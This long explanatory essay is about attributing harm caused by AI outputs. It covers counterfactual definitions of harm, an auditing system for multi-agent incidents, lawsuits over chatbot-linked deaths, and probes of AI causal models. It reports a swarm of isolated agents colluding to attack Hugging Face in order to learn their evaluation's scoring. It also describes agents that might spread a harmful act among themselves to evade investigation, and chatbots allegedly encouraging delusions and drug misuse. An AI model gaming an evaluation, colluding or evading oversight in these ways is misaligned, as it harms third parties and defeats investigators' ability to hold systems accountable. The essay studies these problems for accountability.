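- **H2:** X = x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, where "caused" has the 2015 meaning.

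It *strictly* harms them if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The manufacturer's rule gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the car will crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. He would have been hurt much more badly if the car had done nothing. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the other car.

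To apply H2, we change "steer into the fence" to "do nothing" and hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. If the default is being unhurt, the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without that fact held fixed, doing nothing would have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

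Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him compared with alerting him. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis lets both sides state exactly what they disagree about, which here is whether "alert Bob" belongs among the options. They do not try to settle the disagreement.

If the default action is "do nothing", the formula from Richens and colleagues gives no harm, because 0.5 is better than 0. If the default is "alert Bob", and he would then have avoided a crash, the formula gives a harm of 0.5.

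### A case on which the two definitions disagree

Requiring strict harm removes most of the disagreement in the car case, but it does not work if the alternative would have been exactly as bad. Suppose the chest-pain user can drive, but the bridge on the only road to the hospital has just collapsed in the dark. The assistant told the user to rest, and the heart attack killed them. If it had told them to go, they would have driven off the edge and died.

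If "go" is the default action, the advice did no harm, since the user would have died either way. The definition from Beckers and colleagues lets us change the advice to "go" while holding fixed the fact that the user did not fall from the bridge. The user then reaches the hospital and lives, so the advice caused the death. If the default is staying alive, the advice harmed the user, and it strictly harmed them because death on the bridge would have been no worse.

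Richens and colleagues object that this rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions. The bridge looks like an example, but its equations have the same form as those for the tablets, because in both cases, if we take away what killed the user, something else kills them. Anyone who blames the pharmacy for a death that would have happened anyway has to explain why the assistant is different.

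One possible explanation is that the heart attack was already under way when the user took the tablets, whereas the fall from the bridge would have resulted from the other advice. A more general version of Richens and colleagues' formula can make this distinction because it counts only effects along chosen causal paths. An investigator could restrict the paths for the tablets but not for the bridge. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the investigator an extra way to tailor the result, and they ask for a principled rule for choosing paths.

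### How much depends on the default

Suppose 45% of severely ill users would come to harm if the assistant sent no reply at all. For the user who was told to rest and came to harm, the formula from Richens and colleagues then gives:

| Default action | Harm done by "rest" |
|---|---|
| "Go to hospital" | 0.6 to 1 |
| No reply | 0.1 to 1 |
| "Rest at home" | 0 |

The last row matters if medical guidelines recommend rest for the symptoms the user described. As an objection, Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the prescription with itself and gives a harm of zero.

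Richens and colleagues do not require the default to be what a good doctor would do, which weakens this objection. They suggest comparing with a placebo to measure the harm a medicine does, and with standard clinical practice to measure the harm from negligence. The doctor's prescription was harmful in the first comparison but not in the second, which seems right. An investigator who reports a single figure should therefore also state the default used.

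A default utility needs just as much justification. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, this plausibly harms the waiter, but in a country where nobody expects a tip, it only fails to benefit the waiter. The causal model is the same in both countries, but the default differs. Whether a missing warning is a harm also depends on the default. If the user could reasonably expect a medical assistant to mention danger signs, the default includes the warning, whereas a neighbor who said nothing may only have failed to help.

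They also describe a dispute similar to the chest-pain case. An AI system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumor and the patient dies. The family compares this result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy should count. The family and the hospital can agree on every causal fact and still disagree about the default.

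### Audita

The system that Du and Chen describe in their August 2026 preprint puts several of these ideas to work. Audita investigates harm caused by groups of AI agents and robots that send one another commands. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and a recorder seals them so that later changes are detectable. The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun every component exactly.
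- Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages, though the agents themselves may behave as badly as they like.

Audita's causal analysis has three steps. The *gate* step removes any command whose intended effect never reached the outcome, such as the advice in the tablets case. The *grade* step applies the 2015 definition to the remaining commands and calculates ρ. A command that an agent had a duty to send but did not, such as an emergency stop, has its own variable. The *certify* step reruns the incident without each cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin declared in advance.

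Audita then records separately whether each agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether this made a difference and how bad the outcome was. An agent can therefore break a rule without causing the harm, or the reverse.

Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems together, with some faults introduced on purpose. They measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones. A language model that read the transcript had an error of 0.589. Changing a single step at a time, as Shah and CausalFlow do, gave an error of 0.408, and Shapley values gave 0.223. Audita had an error of 0.159 without access to the correct answers.

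Most of that improvement comes from the duties. When Du and Chen removed them and kept only the causal analysis, the error was 0.408, the same as for changing one step at a time. They defined the true degrees using both duties and Chockler and Halpern's measure, so the comparison favors a method built on those two. On the smallest of the three models they tried, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita.

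They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents based on 42 public reports about robots. It includes cases with two sufficient commands, overtaken commands and missing stop commands, and Audita made no errors on them. This shows that the calculation works when the causal structure is known, but not that the definition matches what a court would decide. The results from 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault are more useful. Language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none", while Audita never named one.

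Audita has several limitations. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it did not shift it onto anyone else. It handles only harms that happen at a definite moment, not damage that builds up slowly. The computation doubles with each additional candidate cause, and Audita can handle about eight candidates in one second. Most of the method requires the ability to rerun the system. A reduced version, given only the transcripts in Who&When, named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the best language-model method. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

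They also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, an auditor who has only the record cannot both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Findings of fault also depend heavily on which duties are chosen. In one test, they changed only the standard of conduct and kept the causal facts the same, and the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

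An agent with a valid key can make an innocent agent a genuine cause of harm by following the rule "issue the harmful command if the other agent's message arrives, and otherwise behave". The harm then would not have happened without the innocent agent's message. This attack succeeded in all 600 simulated incidents where Du and Chen tried it, but Audita never assigned fault to the innocent agent, because that agent had broken no duty.

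### Seven hundred participants

An incident in July 2026 raised these problems on a much larger scale. OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation they were taking was scored.

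These findings establish who took part and suggest why, but a count of participants does not show how many were causes. Suppose any 50 of the 700 agents would have been enough. Removing one would have changed nothing. Preventing the attack would have required removing at least 651, so each participant is part of a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1/651. Now suppose the same 700 agents took part, but one made the attack possible and did all the damage, while the other 699 had no effect. That agent has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0.

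An agent could also be a cause without joining the attack. If one of the roughly 500 others posted a message that the attackers needed, the harm depended on that agent. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need to know what each agent contributed and what the rest would have done without it. Rerunning the swarm with some agents or messages removed could provide evidence, but with 1,200 agents they could test only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents that expect an investigation could deliberately spread a harmful act among themselves so that removing any single agent would make no difference.

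## Harms that pass through a person's decision

When the chest-pain assistant advises a user to rest, the user still decides whether to lie down, phone a relative or call an ambulance. Advice does harm only when someone acts on it, and the user's decision is the only step that developers can't fully record or rerun.

The earlier graph had a single arrow from the advice to the harm. A fuller graph of a conversation with two exchanges needs the user's state S (mood and beliefs as well as illness), the messages X, the replies A, the decision D and the harm H:

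- S₁ → X₁ → A₁: the user's state shapes the message, and the message shapes the reply
- S₁ → S₂ ← A₁: the reply may calm, frighten or convince the user
- S₂ → X₂ → A₂: the changed state shapes the next message and, through it, the next reply
- S₂ → D ← A₂: the user decides
- D → H ← S₂: the decision and the illness together determine the harm

Each reply also depends on everything earlier in the transcript. In principle, researchers can still estimate a reply's effect on harm from complete transcripts with known outcomes, but positivity is nearly impossible to satisfy when the "output" is several months of conversation. They can't estimate the effect of the decision D on the harm H from transcripts, because S₂ influences both and nobody records it.

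Replay has a different problem, because the developer can generate a new first reply, but the user wrote the second message after reading the old one. A second language model could play the user, but the result would depend on how well it imitates that person. An assistant that relied on its own causal model would need an equation for the person's decisions, but it has seen only what they typed. Outside evidence is more useful here, since relatives, phone records and past behaviour can show how someone tends to respond to advice.

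The graph also treats a decision like any other variable. An equation calculates it from the user's state, the advice and some unobserved factors. Keeping those factors the same in the imagined world assumes a definite answer to what this user would have decided. Someone who thinks free choices stay partly open until people make them can reject that assumption and still accept that advice changes the probability of each choice. On that view, even someone who knew everything about the user could give only a probability for what they would have decided. Civil courts require only a probability, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem.

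### Whether the user would have listened

Suppose the developer follows up the severe cases and learns where people went. Of the people told "rest", 80% stayed at home, as did 20% of those told "go". Whatever the advice, 60% of those who stayed at home came to harm, compared with 10% of those who went to hospital. These figures give the same overall harm rates as earlier, 50% after "rest" and 20% after "go".

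We can sort the 400 severe users the assistant told to rest if we assume that nobody does the opposite of what it says and that the advice affects harm only through where the user goes.

| | Users | Harmed after "rest" | Would be harmed after "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay at home either way | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| Would follow the advice | 240 | 144 | 24 |
| Would go to hospital either way | 80 | 8 | 8 |
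| All | 400 | 200 | 80 |

The family's user stayed at home, so is one of the 192 harmed users in the first two rows. The advice made no difference to 48 of them. Of the other 144, at least 120 would have been safe if the advice had been "go". The probability of necessity is therefore between 120/192 and 144/192, or 0.625 to 0.75. The range based on the two rates of harm alone was 0.6 to 1.

Evidence about the person can change this range considerably. A user who had written "I'll do whatever you tell me" probably belongs in the second row, where the range is 0.83 to 1. A user who had already sent away an ambulance that a neighbour called probably belongs in the first row, where the probability is close to zero.

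The weakest assumption is that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. If everyone who stayed at home after "go" did so to defy the advice, then all the users who stayed at home after "rest" would have gone to hospital if told to, and the range would again be 0.83 to 1.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT. What they say about those conversations is, for now, allegation. Many of the suits involve GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and retired in February 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*

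In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his sued in a federal one. According to Legal Newsline, Soelberg's estate claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions, told him that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions and violence in a way that caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused his. Seeborg also had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026).

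The ruling decides only that both suits can continue, but the distinction is a good one. On the families' account, the replies led to the delusions, which then led to the two deaths by different paths. Adams died because her son decided to attack her, while his suicide may have resulted partly from killing her. A reply that calmed his suspicion of his mother might have saved her and still left him suicidal. The complaint also mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol, which could have affected both what he wrote and what he did. Adams herself decided nothing, so nobody can attribute her death to her own use of the chatbot.

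Sam Nelson, 19, died in May 2025 after combining kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects), the prescription drug Xanax and alcohol. His parents sued in May 2026. According to the complaint, as described in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice that led to fatal overdose* (2026), ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs, began to do so after GPT-4o launched, and encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom. The but-for question has at least two parts: whether he would have taken the Xanax without that advice, and whether he would have survived without the Xanax. The alcohol complicates the second part. OpenAI says the version he used is no longer available, so outsiders may also be unable to replay his conversations.

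Mathias Habib was 15 when he died by suicide in April 2026. His parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness, that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering, and that police found no family or emotional cause. This argument by elimination rules out the confounders that investigators usually look for, but not a cause that he kept to himself, since some people who die by suicide have shown nobody any sign of distress.

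The family's second causal claim concerns the lack of a warning to his parents. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, 23 days before he died, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that his parents say nobody alerted them. The effect of a warning would have depended on their decisions as well as his. It may be easier to show what they would have done than what he would have done, because they can testify, although they would do so knowing that he died.

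A suit from October 2026 resembles the chest-pain example. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* reports her parents' claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days. Such deaths are a recognised complication of epilepsy, so she might have died without the schedule, just as the user with chest pain might have died of a heart attack even in hospital. Her parents also allege that the chatbot praised her for declining a blood test that could have shown falling levels of the drug. If so, its outputs also reduced the evidence available for judging their effects.

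OpenAI has set out its defence most fully in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Its answer says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also argues that his own misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part" (quoted in Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

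These arguments concern different parts of the causal graph. Earlier risk factors raise the chance that he would have died anyway, which lowers the probability of necessity but doesn't make it zero, because a person at high risk can also be the most easily influenced. The 100 referrals are outputs too, and perhaps protective ones, so the answer depends on whether the claim is about particular replies or the whole conversation. The misuse argument starts from the premise that his choice was a link in the causal chain, and is about who should answer for it.

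### What a court has to find

American courts usually require but-for cause, but California courts tell juries to decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The state's Supreme Court preferred this wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) because jurors tended to misunderstand the older term "proximate cause".

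The substantial-factor test usually includes the but-for test, because under the standard instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts make an exception when each of two independent causes was enough to produce the harm, as with the assistant's messages to the user and the daughter.

A plaintiff in a civil case must show that the probability of causation is above one half. When the only evidence is a pair of harm rates, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − r_go/r_rest. This lower bound exceeds one half exactly when the output more than doubles the risk. A federal appeals court applied that rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when it asked the plaintiffs to show that a drug for morning sickness more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The chest-pain advice meets the standard for severe cases, where the rates are 50%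 and 20%. For mild cases the rates are 2% and 1%, so the bound is exactly one half and does not meet the standard.

Doubling the risk is sufficient, but not necessary, for the probability of causation to exceed one half. If the risk rises by only half, the lower bound on that probability is one third, but the true probability may still be above one half. A smaller increase therefore doesn't let a plaintiff prove causation from rates alone, but it doesn't disprove causation either.

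The court's probability also has to account for doubt about the study. If a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer's figures are sound, and that the advice made no difference if they are not, a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The family would then need evidence about this user to raise the probability above one half.

Even a proven but-for cause may not lead to liability if someone's later choice counts as a superseding cause, meaning one that breaks the causal chain. A foreseeable choice generally does not break it, especially if the risk of that choice is what made the conduct careless. A medical assistant that gives dangerous advice is dangerous because people may follow it, so a user's choice to follow it is foreseeable. Crimes and suicides are harder cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone whose negligence caused a mental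 illness can be liable for a resulting suicide if the victim acted on an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the victim could have controlled it. Applying that test requires evidence about S₂ on the final night, which is where the logs are weakest.

Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI, in the suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that a chatbot is not liable for a third party's criminal use of factual information. The argument is strongest where the information was easy to find elsewhere, because the attack might well have happened without the chatbot. It is weaker against a claim that the chatbot encouraged the attacker, because encouragement influences the attacker's decision.

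### No decision on causation yet

No public ruling appears to have decided whether a chatbot's outputs caused a death. Mondaq noted in early 2026 that the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and that *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier suit about a teenager's death, had settled before the court reached the merits. The defendants in that suit, Character.AI and Google, agreed to settle several such suits with no admission of liability in the filings, according to Fortune (2026). Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the amended Florida suits.

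An order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) deals with a petition to coordinate eight California state cases and lists the suit by Adams's estate among several that might join them. Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case to join as well.

The nearest thing to a precedent is a social media case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta had been negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to the plaintiff, K.G.M. (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Verdict Form*, 2026). The defence's alternative explanation was her life and background. As Thomson Reuters (2026) notes in its legal analysis, people easily overlook that a negligent party need not be the sole cause of a harm.

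The comparison with chatbots is limited. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial*, the judge and lawyers repeatedly told jurors to ignore the content that K.G.M. had seen. The suits against OpenAI are largely about content, because ChatGPT wrote the sentences in dispute. That may help the plaintiffs, who can point to particular words, but they still have to show what effect those words had.

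### Rules that shift the burden of proof

Nelson's parents cite section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault, so the plaintiff still has to prove that the output caused the harm. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case blames the user, not the model's autonomy, so the law doesn't bar it. Nelson died before the law took effect, which may give OpenAI a reason to dispute whether it applies.

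The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have gone further. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output, unless the defendant rebutted it. The presumption did not cover the link between the output and the damage, which in these cases runs through the user's decision, so the claimant would still have had to show that link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

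The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove that a defect caused the damage. It covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. They must also presume causation if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption, and can also argue that advice is mere information, which the directive's recitals say is not a product.

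A presumption of this kind could decide many cases, because the range for the probability of necessity often includes one half when the harm is rare. Whichever side bears the burden of proof loses on such evidence. The developer's best chance of rebutting the presumption would be evidence about the individual, such as proof that the user never read the reply.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 may not have to prove that a reply caused any particular death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the states' primary charge as making unfounded claims of safety. A charge like that depends mainly on what OpenAI said and knew.

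### Randomised trials and changes of model

A trial can randomise which assistant people use, if any, and leave the decisions to them. This measures the effect of the assistant's output through those decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be present and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group whose members used any source they liked.

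On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants left out important details and did not always take up a correct suggestion. A test that grades only the model's replies can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of their effect on what people do. The participants were not ill, though, and someone with real chest pain may follow advice more readily, or ignore it out of fear.

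It would be unethical to randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. But a developer could randomise safeguards whose value is uncertain, such as how early the assistant suggests calling a crisis line, and record whether users seek help. Deaths are too rare for most trials to detect a change in them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 deaths per 100,000 users, a trial would need roughly 2.4 million people in each group. OpenAI has enough users for this, since CNA reports that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, but it lacks a link from those users to their death certificates.

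Researchers could study larger samples without running a trial by using the dates when a model was released and withdrawn. For example, they could compare rates of psychiatric emergencies among users before May 2024, while GPT-4o was in service, and after February 2026. A simple comparison would be weak because chatbot use, other products and the mix of users all changed over the same years. Harm that builds up over months would also be hard to match to these dates. The comparison would improve if some users received a new model earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their health, as in a staggered release. Even then, it would give only the average effect of one model compared with another, which a court could use to get a lower bound for a typical user.

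The Nelson complaint describes a small version of this comparison, in which the system refused before GPT-4o and gave advice after it. This makes it plausible that the new model changed the replies. It is much weaker evidence of what changed Nelson's behaviour, because his drug use may have been changing for other reasons.

### How people assign causality

Juries will decide some of these cases, and people don't judge causes by the but-for test alone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which somebody's bank accounts were hacked, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss. They also rated blame, foreseeability and how likely the loss would have been without that party.

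In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's average was 82 and the AI's was 62. Yet in that version, participants saw no significant difference between how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI. Counterfactual dependence therefore does not fully explain the causal ratings, which Carro and Lagnado suggest reflected how autonomous each party seemed.

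The third experiment is closest to the lawsuits because the AI gives an instruction and a person carries it out. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, the person's rating was about 83 and the AI's about 57. When the AI told the person only to make money, the person's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30. A juror who shared these intuitions would tend to see the user's choice as the main cause, at least when the user meant to do wrong. None of the stories involved a frightened or deluded person who trusted bad advice, so the ratings may not apply to the Soelberg or Habib cases.

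When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, even though the developer was far from the harm. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Ratings of the user also fell when the story split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI chose the means, the user's causal rating dropped from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing.

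Part of that drop may come from differences between the participants, because Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for the two experiments, with average ages of about 38 and 45. But if the effect is real, a lawyer could halve a user's apparent causal role by describing the software in more detail, even though the added detail doesn't change what would have happened without the user's request.

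## What tests show about the causal models inside current systems

The third view depends on AI systems having learned what their outputs do to people. Richens and colleagues' theorems describe idealised agents, so only experiments can show whether current systems have learned this. The results are easy to misread because the phrase "causal model of an AI" has two meanings. It can mean an account of which inputs and internal parts of the system produced an output, or the system's own account of the world, including the effects of its outputs.

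Attributing the harm in the chest-pain case to the assistant's advice requires a statement about the world, such as that resting kept the user from treatment and the delay led to the harm. Most methods for studying the inside of a network produce statements about the network instead, such as that the note about panic attacks produced the grade "mild", which produced the advice to rest.

Experiments that test only an agent's behavior also leave its expectations unknown. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, studied an agent that had learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. During training, the type of floor (grass or sand) always matched the side that held the reward. With the reward on the left, the agent turned left 99.6% of the time. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, that fell to 53.6%, while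 changing the floor changed the agent's turn almost every time. The agent was following the floor, which nobody could have learned by watching it succeed in training. But the experiment doesn't show what, if anything, the agent expected to find at the end of the corridor.

### Probes, patches and causal abstraction

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts a fact from these activations. To look for information about severity in the chest-pain assistant, a researcher would record its activations on messages that doctors had graded, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe grades the new messages correctly, the activations contain information about severity, but the assistant might not use it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout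 in Learned World Models* (2026) cites control experiments from 2019 that established this limit, and describes the move from probes to interventions as the response to it.

Activation patching is one such intervention. The researcher runs the network on a mild message and a severe one, copies the activations at some layer from the mild run into the severe run, and lets the network finish. If the advice changes from "go" to "rest", those activations influence the advice.

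In an interchange intervention, a researcher patches a network's activations and checks the result against a causal model's prediction. The researcher writes a causal model of the computation, such as message → grade → advice, with the rule that a mild grade produces "rest". They then choose the activations that supposedly hold the grade, swap them between many pairs of messages, and compare the network's advice with the written model's output after the same swap. If the two nearly always agree, the written model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model whose variables correspond to parts of the network and respond to interventions in the same way. The grade may be spread across many neurons, and a method called Distributed Alignment Search looks for variables spread out in this way.

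These methods can test either kind of causal model, depending on which one the researcher writes down. The model above describes how the assistant picks its advice. To test the assistant's account of the world, a researcher would need to write down a model that includes harm as a variable, and the assistant would need to have activations that represent things like "the user stays at home".

The term "causal world model" is confusing here because *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses it for a representation of the world that affects the network's output, even if the network has not learned what causes what. In the paper's example, a neuron tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. When researchers fixed the neuron's value, the sentiment of the text that the network wrote changed accordingly. The network therefore used a representation of the reviewer's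 mood, but the experiment did not test whether it had learned what puts reviewers in a bad mood.

### A small network that learned causal models

The clearest case of a network learning causal models of its subject matter comes from a toy experiment. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, used structural causal models with four variables and equations of the form

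Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼVᵢ.

Each Uⱼ is a small random disturbance, and each of the ten weights w is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. A zero weight between two variables means there is no arrow between them.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next word in two kinds of text about causal models, both written in a made-up language. The first kind named a model, listed the variables set from outside, and gave the noisy values that resulted. The second kind gave some observations and an intervention, followed by the correct counterfactual answer. For instance, suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, with V₁ observed at 2.0 and V₂ at 2.3. Then U₂ was 0.3, and if V₁ had been −1.0, V₂ would have been −0.7.

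For 1,000 of the models, the network was trained only on the noisy data, not on counterfactual answers, so it can't have memorised them. It still answered counterfactual questions about these models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average. In the conference version of the work, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network must have combined causal structures it discovered with a general method for counterfactual inference that it learned from the other models.

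Finding the causal model inside the network was harder than showing that the network had one. In the lowest layer, probes for the ten weights were 33% accurate, which is chance. At the best layer for each weight, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and it was between 65% and 77% for the weights of the six possible arrows. If the probes' errors were independent, they would get all ten weights right only about 2% of the time, although the network's answers were almost perfect.

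Butkus and Kriegeskorte also edited the network's activations so that a probe read the weight from V₁ to V₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers then changed to match the altered model. Supporting the third view requires this kind of evidence, because it shows the network using a representation of what causes what. However, their preliminary report shows only one such edit, at a layer where the probe for that weight was right just 40% of the time.

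The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained on prediction can never learn more than correlations. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training text labelled every intervention as an intervention and included millions of worked counterfactuals. The equations also all had the same simple form, so data on interventions were enough to determine the counterfactuals, whereas the equations for heart attacks have no comparable constraint on their form.

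A network can also learn causal structure by acting. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) let an agent set variables in small causal graphs, each with one hidden variable, and then tested it on the effect of a new intervention. After this practice, which chat assistants don't get, the agent could choose informative interventions and make counterfactual predictions on graphs it had never seen.

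### Good predictions without the underlying law

An AI system can predict outcomes accurately with a poor model of what causes them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's laws should have picked up this task quickly. The formula that best described the predicted forces did not resemble Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

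Their general method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a network extrapolates from a few examples. It requires a proposed world model that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In the simplest version, the researchers give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network briefly on a few labelled inputs, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings. Two measures summarise the results:

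- *respecting state*: how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction
- *distinguishing state*: how often two inputs in different states get different predictions

For the chest-pain assistant, the states could be "mild" and "severe". If the assistant groups messages by severity, "an elephant is sitting on my chest" and "crushing pain, left arm numb" should get the same label in almost every repetition. If it groups them by wording or length, they will often get different labels.

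An ordinary probe could miss this difference. Vafa and colleagues point out that when activations support several ways of dividing inputs into states, a probe can't show which one the network uses. In the board game Othello, networks appeared to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the full state of the board.

Networks trained on prediction may sometimes learn the underlying model. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network was trained on data with labelled interventions, while the orbit network was trained only on undisturbed orbits. The tests also differed, since the orbit network had to predict forces, which were a new kind of output for it, whereas the counterfactual questions had a familiar format. Medical text falls between the two kinds of training data, because it includes many reports of trials but far more accounts of what happened to particular patients. An assistant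 might therefore predict harm well for ordinary messages and still be wrong about what would change if it gave different advice.

### Reading a graph out of a trained system

Several researchers have tried to extract a causal graph from a network that was trained only to predict. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the true causes can be identified from how strongly a forecasting transformer's output responds to each earlier input. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, extract a graph from a pretrained model and a single sequence of events, and list patients' medical histories as one possible use. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) looks for causal structure in a language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones.

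Such results need careful controls. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues examined a simple readout that had seemed to recover which series of measurements help to predict which others. They tested it against controls of matching size and concluded that it did not discover causal structure. Even a successful readout of this type starts from statistical dependence, so it needs assumptions to infer causal relationships. These assumptions usually rule out hidden common causes, but in chest-pain conversations severity is a hidden common cause unless the message reveals it.

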